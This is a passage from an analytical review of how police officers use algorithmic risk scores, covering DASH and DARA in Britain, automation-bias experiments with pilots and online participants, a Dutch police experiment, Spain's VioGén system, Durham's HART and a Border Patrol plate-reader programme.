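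That last improvement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had trained the models to treat a missed case as 5 to 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes a model flag many more people. With an AUC of 0.64 at most, a model that misses 24% of the cases with later violence must wrongly flag at least 48% of those without it. The officers' figures imply that they wrongly flagged about 8%. No force could give intensive protection to half of its caseload, so the AUC is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the gain is modest.

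A correct "high" grade can also look mistaken if protection prevents the violence it predicted. Turner and colleagues think this effect was small, partly because information about charges did not improve their predictions. Grogger estimated that protection based on DASH had no detectable effect on later violence, whereas criminal charges reduced it by about 40%. Officers also don't always mean a grade as a forecast. They told Myhill's team that they had graded one case "medium", though they considered it low-risk, so that the family would receive bereavement support.

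In *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*, Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025) drew on almost 25,000 incidents from the Dyfed-Powys force in Wales. They compared 62 offenders who later committed murder, attempted murder or similarly serious offences with 432 who had only one recorded incident. Officers using DASH had graded 25.8% of the first group "high" risk at the previous incident, compared with 5.3% of the second group. The AUC was 0.67.

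A "high" grade had a likelihood ratio (see the previous section) of about 5, yet officers had graded three-quarters of the deadly cases lower. Both can be true when officers rarely give a "high" grade. Caulfield and colleagues rightly object to judging a tool only by the cases it missed.

Dyfed-Powys had trained its officers in coercive control, and staff at a headquarters desk told them about earlier incidents while they were at the scene. The researchers suggest that this improved the grades, but they had no other force to compare. Their design also made the task easier, because the comparison group excluded everyone with a second incident, while officers grading the deadly group could often see a history. A five-question version of DASH reached an AUC of 0.80, but the researchers tested it on the same cases they had used to choose the questions, so it may do worse on new ones.

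### From DASH to DARA

In August 2025 Jess Phillips, the British safeguarding minister, said that DASH "doesn't work" (BBC, *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says*). The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) replied that month, in *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), that it knew the form had limitations when frontline officers used it. The NPCC recommends DARA for the first assessment and adds that, in the College of Policing's view, existing predictive models cannot yet replace the interview with the victim or wholly replace professional judgement. Police chiefs had chosen DARA in 2022, but 20 of the 39 forces that answered the BBC were still using DASH.

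DARA has 18 questions, and officers record how often the abuser does certain things instead of answering yes or no. Its designers made it impossible to add up the answers, so the officer has to think about each one before choosing a grade. According to the College of Policing's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour*, the proportion of officers who chose the same grade as a specialist rose by 38% in a West Midlands pilot and by 25% in Sussex. These figures do not measure how well the grades predicted harm. Myhill and colleagues add that officers in the pilots recorded more controlling behaviour but did not always reflect it in the grade.

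### Stated importance and actual grades

Researchers have to infer the weight officers give a fact from their decisions. Grogger used a kind of policy capturing in Manchester, with regression estimating how much each DASH answer influenced officers to give a "high" grade and how strongly it predicted later violence. An injury raised the chance of a "high" grade by 8.4 percentage points more than it raised the chance of violence. For a threat to kill, the gap was 11.5 points. Grogger calls this overreaction, though a small increase in risk can legitimately move a case above the threshold for "high". Officers more clearly neglected alcohol and drugs, which were involved in nearly 40% of incidents and predicted further violence but had no effect on officers' grades.

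In the 2015 survey, 76% of officers had called drug and alcohol abuse very or extremely important. The mismatch is reversed for the victim's fear. Few officers in the survey thought it essential, but an Australian study cited by Robinson and colleagues found it was among the main influences on officers' actual assessments. The survey does match the Manchester grades on injuries and threats. The comparison is rough because the data come from different forces at different times, but it suggests that a survey is a much better guide to what officers have learned to regard as dangerous than to what decides a case. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that officers may call a factor important because it is on their form and their training stressed it.

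A survey built from existing forms also leaves out facts that the forms don't record, and these matter most for judging whether a score narrows an officer's view. The best evidence on how officers use such facts comes from *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026), which corrected for the effect of protection on outcomes and still found that officers predicted poorly. The more skilled officers improved their predictions by using information that the questionnaire does not capture, while the less skilled used such information in ways that made their predictions worse. A score that discouraged officers from using this information could therefore make the more skilled officers less accurate and the less skilled officers more accurate.

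## Experiments that give people a score

Police records can show which facts officers use without a score, but not what a score would change. To find that out, researchers give a score to some people but not others and have both groups judge the same cases. Most of these experiments record whether people agree with the advice. The closest tests of whether people stop looking for other facts come from aviation.

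### A simulated flight

Researchers who study automation bias often refer to an experiment with a flight simulator. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer's help. The computer, which was very reliable but not perfect, tracked the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. Those with only the flight instruments did much better.

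Later studies used this design as a model because it lets researchers tell an error from a reasonable choice. The instruments show the state of the aircraft whatever the computer does, so researchers can count both omission errors and commission errors. The group without the computer shows how often people make these errors without its help.

Police work rarely offers such a clear check. Students in a simulator also lack the experience that might make a professional doubt the computer. The experiment is good evidence that a reliable aid can make people worse at noticing what is in front of them, but it doesn't show how often this happens to officers.

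Professional pilots make these errors too. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

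Some pilots also "remembered" cues that never appeared but that they would have expected if the automation had been right. If officers do the same, they could be sincere but wrong about what they considered before accepting a score.

### Whether people can use a risk score well

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied the question in criminal justice. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group of 1,156 estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Another 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default on a loan. Each person read 40 short profiles based on real records and chose a probability for each, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

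The experiment randomly assigned participants to six groups. The first group saw no score, and the second saw the score beside the profile. The third group's form already had the score filled in as the answer, which they could change. The fourth group made their own estimate before seeing the score and could then revise it. The fifth group saw the score with an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered it. The sixth saw the score and, after each case, the real outcome.

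Green and Chen marked each estimate with a standard formula, in which the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

accuracy = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

A perfect forecast earns 1, and an estimate of 50% always earns 0.75. The average marks were:

| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Score after a first judgement | 0.782 | 0.813 |
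| Score, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *The score's own accuracy* | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Without a score, people judging defendants were no more accurate than if they had answered 50% every time. People who had the score were more accurate in most conditions, but still less accurate than the score alone, so departing from it made their answers less accurate on average.

Participants had almost no information that the algorithm lacked. The loan profiles contained exactly the seven facts that the algorithm used, and the defendant profiles contained the algorithm's five facts plus race and gender. Nobody could discover the equivalent of a broken leg or an entry on another force's database. The experiment therefore shows that people override badly when they have almost no extra information, but it provides little evidence about officers who do have some.

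Participants were also poor at judging when to rely on the score. Green and Chen measured its influence on each estimate as

influence = (*p* − *b*) ÷ (*r* − *b*)

where *p* is the participant's estimate, *r* is the score, and *b* is the average estimate of people who saw no score. If people without a score put a defendant's risk at 40%, the score is 60% and a participant answers 50%, the influence is 0.5. Someone who copies the score has an influence of 1, and someone who ignores it has an influence of 0. If people could tell good scores from bad ones, influence would be higher in cases where the score was more accurate. That happened only for borrowers, and only when participants saw an explanation. In three of the five conditions with defendants, people relied on the score less when it was more accurate.

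The defendant's race also affected how much the score influenced participants. Among those who saw the score without first giving a judgement, a score higher than people's usual estimate had about four times as much influence for Black defendants (0.50) as for white defendants (0.12). This gap of 0.38 shrank to 0.07 among participants who gave a judgement first.

The explanations were partly meant to prevent the double counting seen in an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in *Disparate Interactions*, but they did not make people more accurate. Showing the real outcomes made people less accurate than showing the score alone. After seeing the first outcome, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, apparently because every outcome was either yes or no. But in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who received feedback and a reward rejected more wrong answers. The difference is that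 a puzzle has a right answer, while an estimate of 30% is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen. A force that tells officers how individual cases turned out could therefore lead them to make estimates that are too extreme.

### Whether a score gives risk more weight

A high score may lead someone to favour detention by raising their estimate of the risk, or by making risk seem more important than other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty. In an earlier experiment with 83 law students, a score led to a longer sentence for a high-risk defendant and a shorter one for a low-risk defendant, which fits either explanation.

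In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) designed an experiment to separate the two. Their 2,140 participants, again recruited through Mechanical Turk, considered either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home improvement loans. About three-quarters made decisions, such as whether to detain or release a defendant, and the rest estimated risks. Half of each group saw a score. Green and Chen measured the "perceived risk" for each case as the average estimate from the second group, calculated separately for those who saw the score and those who did not. They did not ask the first group to estimate risk, because the question itself might have made them think about it more.

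They then compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk. If a score only changes people's estimates, the link between perceived risk and decisions should stay the same. It changed. With *r* as perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that 30% is *r* = 3, their results for defendants were:

without a score: log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60*r*

with a score: log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87*r*

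The larger number in front of *r* means that decisions followed risk more closely. At a perceived risk of 30%, the score lowered the chance of detention from about 28% to 22%. At 60%, it raised the chance from about 70% to 79%. The two lines cross at about 42%, so the score made people more lenient below that level and harsher above it.

In the loan setting, the score cut people's average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led them to approve many more loans. But they rejected 23.1% of applications with the score and 22.1% without it. At any given level of perceived risk, the odds of rejection roughly doubled. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. Green and Chen do not know why the loan results differed from the detention results. They suggest that people already think about risk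 when deciding on detention, so the score strengthened a habit. In decisions about government loans, they suggest, it introduced a new worry.

They used simulations to estimate the consequences. If the score had changed only people's estimates, loan rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%, but the extra caution brought them back up to 23.2%. For defendants, the change in how people weighed risk lowered detention rates overall, but more for white defendants than for Black defendants, which widened the gap from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

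The participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. Like the pilots' false memories, this is a reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how a score affected them.

The method has a weakness, however, because "perceived risk" was an average, while each participant acted on a private estimate that could be much higher or lower. Those estimates probably varied less when participants saw a score, which would make the link between average risk and decisions look stronger even if nobody cared more about risk. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates.

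Blurring cannot easily explain the loan results, because rejections rose even where perceived risk was low. But people who estimated the risk of default may have copied lower numbers from the score without feeling less wary of the borrowers. If so, the people deciding on loans may have been just as wary as before, and the apparent increase in caution would come from how the experiment measured risk.

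Despite these doubts, this experiment is the most directly relevant to the worry that a risk level will settle a question that is partly about fairness. The instructions described considerations other than risk, but the profiles contained no facts about what detention would mean for the particular defendant, such as whether a child or a disabled parent depended on them. The results suggest that seeing a score can lead people to give risk more weight against general considerations. They cannot show whether an officer who knows that a suspect is someone's only carer would give that fact less weight after seeing a score.

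Professionals may also react to some scores and ignore others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range.

### Dutch officers and a recommended location

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an online experiment with Dutch police officers, run in May and June 2021. Four local departments invited about 400 officers. The published analysis covers 124 officers, who completed 294 scenarios between them.

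Each officer read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose where to wait for the fleeing suspects. A map showed two locations, and a mock system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers to learn which location most would prefer. After the robbery, for example, officers expect suspects in a fast car to head for the motorway, so the location near the motorway fitted their professional judgement.

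The experiment randomly varied whether the system recommended the location that fitted officers' judgement or the other one, and whether it gave reasons. In the robbery, the reason for the motorway location was that robbery suspects often escape that way, and the reason for the other location was that an officer there could stop the suspects from fleeing into the neighbouring town.

After choosing, officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

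| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Fitted professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice about 0.4 points less when it contradicted their own judgment (β = −0.377, p = .003). Explanations had no significant effect (p = .328). Each extra point of trust raised the odds that officers followed the advice by about 28%.

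Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust such systems blindly and are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias. They say this may help officers catch a system's mistakes, but may also lead them to reject good advice that would have corrected their own.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of explanations. In *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms in street-level police*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Selten (2021) calculated that the sample could reliably detect an effect only if explanations changed the choices of at least 15% of officers. The experiment also tested only short explanations of individual recommendations, so officers might respond differently to training in how a system works and what it leaves out.

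The trust ratings do not prove confirmation bias either. An officer with relevant knowledge should trust a source less when it contradicts that knowledge. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers will take the motorway, and the system picks the right location 70% of the time, independently of what the officer knows. If the system recommends the motorway, the chance that it is right is

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

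If it recommends the other location, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

An officer who trusted agreeing and contradicting recommendations equally would be making a mistake. To show bias, researchers would have to find that officers discounted contradicting advice more than their own knowledge justified. The experiment could not test this because it had no correct location. Officers also did not generally dismiss contradicting advice, since their average trust in it was above the midpoint of the scale.

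### What officers chose without a recommendation

The experiment also had a fifth group that received no recommendation, but the 2023 article leaves it out because it did not help to test the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. The thesis includes it. Its figures show how often officers chose the location that went against usual professional judgement:

| Recommendation | All three scenarios | Robbery and stabbing only |
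|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 67 (27%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Fitted professional judgement | 18 of 132 (14%) | 5 of 90 (6%) |
| Contradicted professional judgement | 56 of 162 (35%) | 31 of 110 (28%) |

Across all three scenarios, officers rejected contradicting advice 65% of the time, so they did not follow the system automatically. Selten also found that fitting advice had a statistically significant effect on choices (p = .024) while contradicting advice did not (p = .258), and took this as a sign of confirmation bias. But fitting advice moved choices by 13 percentage points and contradicting advice by 8, and the difference between these effects could easily be due to chance.

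The burglary scenario also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Officers without a recommendation split evenly between the two locations, so there was no shared professional judgement for the system to contradict. In the other two scenarios, officers had a clear preference, and contradicting advice doubled the share who chose the less favoured location, from 14% to 28%. The change was clearest in the stabbing scenario, where 2 of 25 officers chose the less favoured location without a recommendation, compared with 9 of 28 when the system recommended it without explanation. Selten acknowledges that this looks like automation bias. The numbers are small, and singling out two scenarios after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. Still, the results are no reason to think that officers are immune to automation bias.

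In the burglary and robbery scenarios, even the comparison group read that the system had calculated that the suspects were equally likely to pass either location. This may have led some officers in that group to choose a location they would otherwise have rejected. If so, contradicting advice changed more decisions than the table indicates, and fitting advice changed fewer.

On the other hand, the instructions may have encouraged officers to follow the system. Officers were told that in tests it had usually predicted escape routes better than people. They were asked to take its advice seriously, but were reminded that they could ignore it.

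Choosing where to wait is also quite different from rating a person. Officers can use their training, their experience and the roads on the map to predict an escape route. A custody officer has much less to go on when judging what a stranger will do over the next two years, and may therefore rely more on a score. The system had also already reduced the options to two, so officers could not choose a third location even if they thought it was best, and the experiment could not detect this kind of narrowing.

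Officers had no time to get used to the system. They first saw it in a survey that took about ten minutes and lacked the time pressure of a real pursuit. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used highly reliable systems. An officer who has seen a score appear to be right hundreds of times may check it less than one seeing it for the first time.

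### Why both biases can occur together

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported a similar pattern in 2022, which they call "selective adherence". According to Selten and colleagues, algorithmic advice in that experiment did not override people's stereotypes, and people trusted the advice more when it fitted those stereotypes. Green and Chen's 2019 experiment may be another example, because the same kind of score influenced estimates for Black and white defendants differently.

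These findings do not rule out automation bias, because an officer can show both automation bias and confirmation bias in the same case. An officer who already thinks a domestic abuse report is minor might accept a "low" score because it fits that belief, and never open the national database. Confirmation bias explains why the officer accepted the score, and failing to check the database is an omission error. The same officer might dispute a "high" score and look hard for reasons to lower it. Across many cases, this officer would often disagree with the system and still miss facts when the score matched what they already believed.

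Researchers test for confirmation bias by comparing how people respond to advice that fits their beliefs and advice that contradicts them. Testing for automation bias requires comparing people who receive advice with people who don't, ideally in cases where the advice is wrong and other information shows it. The 2023 Dutch article makes only the first comparison, so it cannot rule out automation bias.

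The experiments also differ in whether participants had anything to check:

| Experiment | What participants could check | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Flight instruments | Responses to events |
| Mosier and colleagues | Other cues in the cockpit | Errors and double-checking |
| Green and Chen, 2019 | Only the profile on the screen | Risk estimates |
| Green and Chen, 2021 | Only the profile on the screen | Risk estimates and decisions |
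| Selten and colleagues | Only the text and the map | Chosen location and trust |

Of these experiments, only the one with pilots recorded whether people checked. The students in the simulator may have looked at their instruments less when they had the computer, or may have looked and failed to register what they saw. The other participants had all the available facts on one screen, so their experiments could not test whether a score stops people from opening a database, phoning a neighbouring force or asking the victim another question.

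## Records and interviews from forces that use scores

Officers on duty can use a phone, check other databases, and question the victim again, which the participants in these experiments could not do. The most frequently quoted figure comes from Spain, where officers reportedly keep VioGén's risk level in about 95% of cases. That figure is old and poorly documented, and a much larger count of follow-up assessments puts the share at 87%. In Durham, officers and the HART algorithm agreed only 55.5% of the time, but the officers had not seen the algorithm's forecast, so this figure does not measure how often officers accept a score.

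### Where the 95% figure comes from

According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by Spain's Interior Ministry, the VioGén system ends each assessment by listing the officer's answers and asking whether the officer agrees with the automatic result. An officer who disagrees can choose another risk level and give reasons. The book reports that agreement is usually very high, "del orden del 95%" (around 95%), citing a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona, one of its contributors.

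The passage gives no sample, period or method, so a reader cannot tell whether the figure covers first assessments, follow-ups or both, or how approximate "around" is. The figure must also describe old versions of the forms. By about 2010, the ministry had finished the versions in use in 2014. It introduced new ones in 2016 and 2019, and replaced the whole system in 2025.

Later accounts have made the number look better supported than it is. AlgorithmWatch attributed it to "a 2014 study". Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, introduced it with "our data shows" but cited the same thesis. In 2024 Spanish officials also gave reporters a figure of about 95%, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. They may have been repeating the old figure or using a newer count, though the article does not describe one.

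Eticas argues in a summary of its audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, that such a high rate of agreement means the decision "is being left to an algorithm". That doesn't follow, since officers may have investigated a case thoroughly and agreed with the result. They can also disagree without recording an override. The 2025 instruction from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad tells officers to complete the initial form as many times as necessary before the case goes to a judge, and treats only the last version as final. This lets them add new information, but an officer who finds "low" implausible could also go back, reconsider the answer about jealousy, and get "medium". The final record would then show that the officer agreed with the software.

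### A count of 252,689 assessments

Much better evidence comes from Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2021), in *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools*. The ministry gave them an anonymised database of cases that police opened between October 2016 and December 2017, with two years of follow-up for each. After cleaning, it held 44,655 cases and 252,689 follow-up assessments. For each assessment, the researchers compared the level VioGén recommended with the level the officer assigned:

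| VioGén's level | Assessments | Kept | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | 117,379 | 87.8% | 12.2% | – |
| Low | 88,000 | 88.4% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Medium | 39,314 | 82.8% | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| High | 5,971 | 75.3% | 1.8% | 22.9% |
| Extreme | 2,025 | 61.7% | – | 38.3% |
| *All* | 252,689 | 86.7% | 8.9% | 4.4% |

Officers changed the level 33,516 times, or in about one assessment in eight. If they had kept it 95% of the time, there would have been fewer than 13,000 changes. Nearly nine in ten of the changes they made moved the case by a single level.

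Both figures could be right, because they may describe different officers. The 2021 study left out first assessments, which an officer often makes within hours of meeting the victim. The unit that protects her does the follow-up assessments. Its officers may have spoken to her several times and learned things the form does not record, so they have more reason to disagree with the score.

Officers lowered 23% of the "high" results and 38% of the "extreme" ones. Workload fits this pattern better than fear of blame, because an officer who mainly wanted to avoid blame would rarely lower a high rating. An "extreme" rating requires police to guard the victim permanently and review the case within 72 hours, while a "medium" rating requires occasional patrols and a review within 30 days. Officers may also have lowered these ratings for good reasons. The ministry designed the follow-up form to reduce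 false alarms, but no form avoids them all, and an officer may know that the aggressor has moved away or is in custody.

At the bottom of the scale, officers raised 12% of the "not appreciated" results. This added only a little work, because 86% of these cases went only to "low", where the victim mostly receives phone calls. Officers were about half as likely to raise a case above "low", which is when patrols begin. This pattern, too, is what one would expect from busy officers, or from officers who thought "not appreciated" was a strange label for a woman who had just reported an assault.

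The study can't show whether the changes made the ratings more accurate, although one of its comparisons seems to. The researchers determined afterwards which level would have been best for each assessment, and by that standard the officers' levels were right 92.5% of the time and VioGén's 80.6%. But if no new incident followed, they treated whatever level the officer had assigned as the best one. If VioGén recommended "high", the officer chose "low", and nothing happened before the next review, the officer was counted as right and the software as wrong, even if the officer had chosen "low" without reading the file. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues point out that this definition ties the result to the officers' choices.

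### Whether officers may lower the level

The 11,129 reductions in this database are hard to reconcile with the common statement that Spanish officers could raise VioGén's level but not lower it. The rule seems to have changed. The ministry's 2018 book describes officers choosing whatever level they consider appropriate, but the ministry's manual for officers, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), lets them correct the automatic result only "al alza", or upwards. So the restriction applied to the later version, and probably not when Zurita Bayona wrote the thesis that the 95% figure comes from.

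Banning officers from lowering a rating raises the acceptance rate even if their judgments don't change. An officer who considers a rating too high can no longer record this, so the case counts as accepted. In the 2021 study, officers lowered the rating in 4.4% of cases. If they had been unable to do so, the acceptance rate would have been about 91% instead of 87%.

The 2019 version also raised some ratings automatically, because its second calculation, for lethal violence, could move a new case up to "medium" or "high". According to the ministry psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, the number of "high" cases almost doubled under this version and the number of "extreme" cases rose. Officers would then have had fewer low ratings to correct by hand. For both reasons, a comparison of acceptance rates from before and after 2019 would not measure officers' attitudes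 alone.

The instruction for the current system, VioGén-2, again defines the officer's power in general terms. The officer makes the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with the software, using the available information, knowledge and experience. Officers can "modify" the result when they have information that justifies it. This definition no longer includes the word "upwards". However, the instruction also requires officers to follow the protocol's other rules when they decide, so the definition alone does not establish that they may now lower a rating.

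### Killings after a low rating

The New York Times examined reports that a Spanish judicial agency released almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports included the risk ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of these women at negligible or low risk. The ministry counts 247 women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment and declined to disclose their ratings, so the 98 cases are not a complete count or a random sample.

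The number 55 means little without knowing how many women receive such ratings. In 2024, 83% of Spain's 92,000 active cases were in the lowest categories. If the ratings had no connection with later killings, about 81 of the 98 women should have had a low rating. The remaining 17% of cases accounted for 43 killings, so the relative rate was

(43 ÷ 17) ÷ (55 ÷ 83) = 3.8

Women rated "medium" or above were almost four times as likely to be killed as women rated lower. This is a rough estimate because it compares ratings from 2010 to 2022 with the caseload of 2024. It may also understate how well the ratings identified danger, since police gave more protection to women with higher ratings.

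The count also doesn't show what the officers did. Some may have accepted a low level without thinking, others may have investigated properly and found nothing to justify a higher one, and others may have lowered a "medium" rating themselves. To identify an officer's mistake, a reviewer would need the completed form, the level the software returned, and the facts the officer could have discovered at the time. The ministry adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner from the one police had assessed.

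Victims may also withhold facts that would raise their rating. Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, told The New York Times that she repeatedly received a "low" rating because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. She knew some of the officers personally. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to "extreme" and she received round-the-clock protection. An officer who accepted the earlier ratings could have underestimated the danger even after weighing everything in the file correctly.

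### The case of Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022, in a flat outside Madrid, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack during an argument and beat her with a piece of it. Neighbours heard her screams, and the couple's four children were at home. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered VioGén's 35 questions, the software rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband was released after a night in custody. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and then killed himself.

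The New York Times found several sources of information that the police had apparently not used. Hemid's neighbours said nobody had interviewed them. Nobody had interviewed the administrators of her children's school either, though they said they had seen signs of trouble. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home.

An officer should gather the facts before completing the form, so the score may not have caused these gaps. If the police failed to speak to the neighbours before they had a rating, the rating cannot have been the reason, though it could have discouraged them from continuing their enquiries afterwards. The police have not released the completed form, so nobody outside the police can check which answers produced "low", whether any of them were wrong, or whether the officer considered a higher level.

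The rating seems to have mattered more in the following weeks. Within days a court granted Hemid a restraining order, so the low rating did not stop a judge from protecting her. But her family and friends say that her husband largely ignored the order, moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law says he asked her public lawyer for help, and the lawyer told him that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". If his account is accurate, the lawyer assumed that a rating from January would decide how the police responded to later threats. A breach of a restraining order should lead police to reassess a case. It isn't known whether anyone reported these breaches to the police, or whether the police assessed her again.

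Hemid was born in Morocco, and many who knew her blamed a justice system that overlooks violence against immigrant women. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an evaluation by researchers in Valencia, reports signs that women born abroad receive less protection, or less effective protection, under VioGén. The evaluation also says that the available data are too incomplete for a firm conclusion, and the data can't explain what happened in Hemid's case.

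### The ministry's defence

The Interior Ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women. According to government figures, the share of cases with a repeat attack has fallen from 40% to about 15% since 2007. López Ossorio told The New York Times that there would be more killings without the system. The ministry also argues that killings are too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed after an assessment.

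The large fall in repeat attacks doesn't show how much VioGén contributed. Spain introduced the software along with new laws, specialist police units and regular contact with victims, and it has no comparable group of cases without the system. Martínez Garay finds the ministry's claim consistent with the available data and urges caution about criticism based on killings, because no system could reduce them to zero. The evaluation's main criticism is that the ministry releases too little data for outsiders to check the system properly.

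In other cases, a high rating probably saved a life. Ángeles Carmona, who heads a Spanish judicial body on domestic violence, described one from Seville to AlgorithmWatch. VioGén had rated a man as high-risk, and he had to wear a tracking wristband. When the police saw its signal moving quickly towards the victim's home, they went there and broke in just in time to stop him from suffocating her with a pillow. Like the Hemid case, this one shows a possible result of a rating but not how common that result is.

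Keeping 95% of the ratings would be sensible if they were nearly always right, so their accuracy is the most useful thing to know when judging officers. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* followed 7,147 new complaints made under the 2016 version. Police recorded a new offence in 14.3% of them. The form flagged 79% of the cases with a new offence, but correctly left only 35% of the others unflagged. Of the women it flagged, 17% suffered a new offence, compared with 9% of those it did not flag.

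A rating from that form therefore put the estimated risk only a few percentage points above or below the 14.3% average. Police protection may have prevented some offences and made the form look less accurate than it was. Even so, the forecast is weak enough that an officer could easily learn something that should change the rating. Martínez Garay similarly finds that VioGén is good at identifying women who will not be attacked again, but that many "high" and "extreme" ratings are not followed by another assault.

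### Forecasts by Durham's officers

Durham had its custody officers record their own forecasts using HART's three levels. They chose the same level as HART in 55.5% of cases. The force was still hiding HART's forecasts from them at that stage, so the other 44.5% were not overrides.

The officers chose "moderate" in 61.4% of cases, which alone would have produced a good deal of agreement with HART. If HART had rated half of the suspects "moderate" and a quarter each "low" and "high", and the officers had split their remaining forecasts equally between "low" and "high", then randomly shuffled officer forecasts would still have matched HART's about 40% of the time. These shares for HART are invented, but the comparison shows that 55.5% is not a high level of agreement.

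Officers may have favoured "moderate" because it is never more than one level out, which makes it the least embarrassing forecast to get wrong. An officer who rates a future murderer "low" has made a terrible mistake, and one who rates a harmless person "high" has treated them unfairly. It is impossible to tell from the records whether an officer who chose "moderate" really expected moderate risk or was refusing to commit.

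The later comparison, in which HART was right in 53.8% of cases and the officers in 52.2%, measured accuracy, not agreement. Two forecasters with almost the same accuracy can still disagree about a large share of the suspects if they make mistakes in different cases. An overall accuracy figure also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the forecaster rates a future murderer "low" or a shoplifter "high".

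The officers in this later pilot may also have made their forecasts without seeing HART's, but this is less certain. If they did, unaided officers were about as accurate overall as the algorithm. If some saw HART's forecast first, part of the similarity could come from copying it. Either way, these figures don't measure how often Durham officers who could see a forecast looked for further facts or changed the outcome for a suspect because of those facts.

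### What officers say about their scores

Marciniak interviewed seven officers about the score they see every day in the English force that multiplies the risk of reoffending by past harm. The officers did not treat the score as final, and they questioned it when it did not match what they knew. But they also worried about being blamed if they ignored a high score and the person then committed a serious offence.

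Fear of criticism could narrow an officer's options without changing the officer's opinion. A sergeant might know that a man's score reflects burglaries from years ago and that he now has a job and a stable home. If the sergeant keeps him on the list anyway because nobody will criticise that choice, the favourable facts have had no effect on the decision, even though the sergeant could truthfully tell an interviewer that he had considered them.

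Seven interviews in one force cannot show how common such behaviour is. The officers were also keen users of the score who had probably thought about its weaknesses more than most. A colleague who works down the list without opening a file would be less likely to volunteer for an interview or to admit the habit in one. The officers' accounts may also be unreliable, since people in the experiments with pilots and with risk scores described their own decisions in ways that did not match what they had done.

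The police interviewees in Babuta and Oswald's study were divided. Their remarks described an output getting "into the head", but also officers who often disagreed with the algorithm. Both observations may be accurate, since they came from people in different forces who used different tools, and an officer can argue with a score and still use it as a starting point.

### Drivers stopped after a software flag

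In November 2025 the Associated Press described a US Border Patrol system in which an algorithm's output starts an investigation. Cameras across the country record number plates, and the algorithm flags vehicles whose routes look suspicious. Federal agents may pass the information to local police, who stop the driver.

The officers usually recorded another ground for the stop, such as speeding, a failure to signal, tinted windows or an air freshener that blocked the view. An offence like this can make a stop lawful, but it doesn't explain why police chose that car over others committing the same offence. The driver, and perhaps later a court, would see only the traffic offence.

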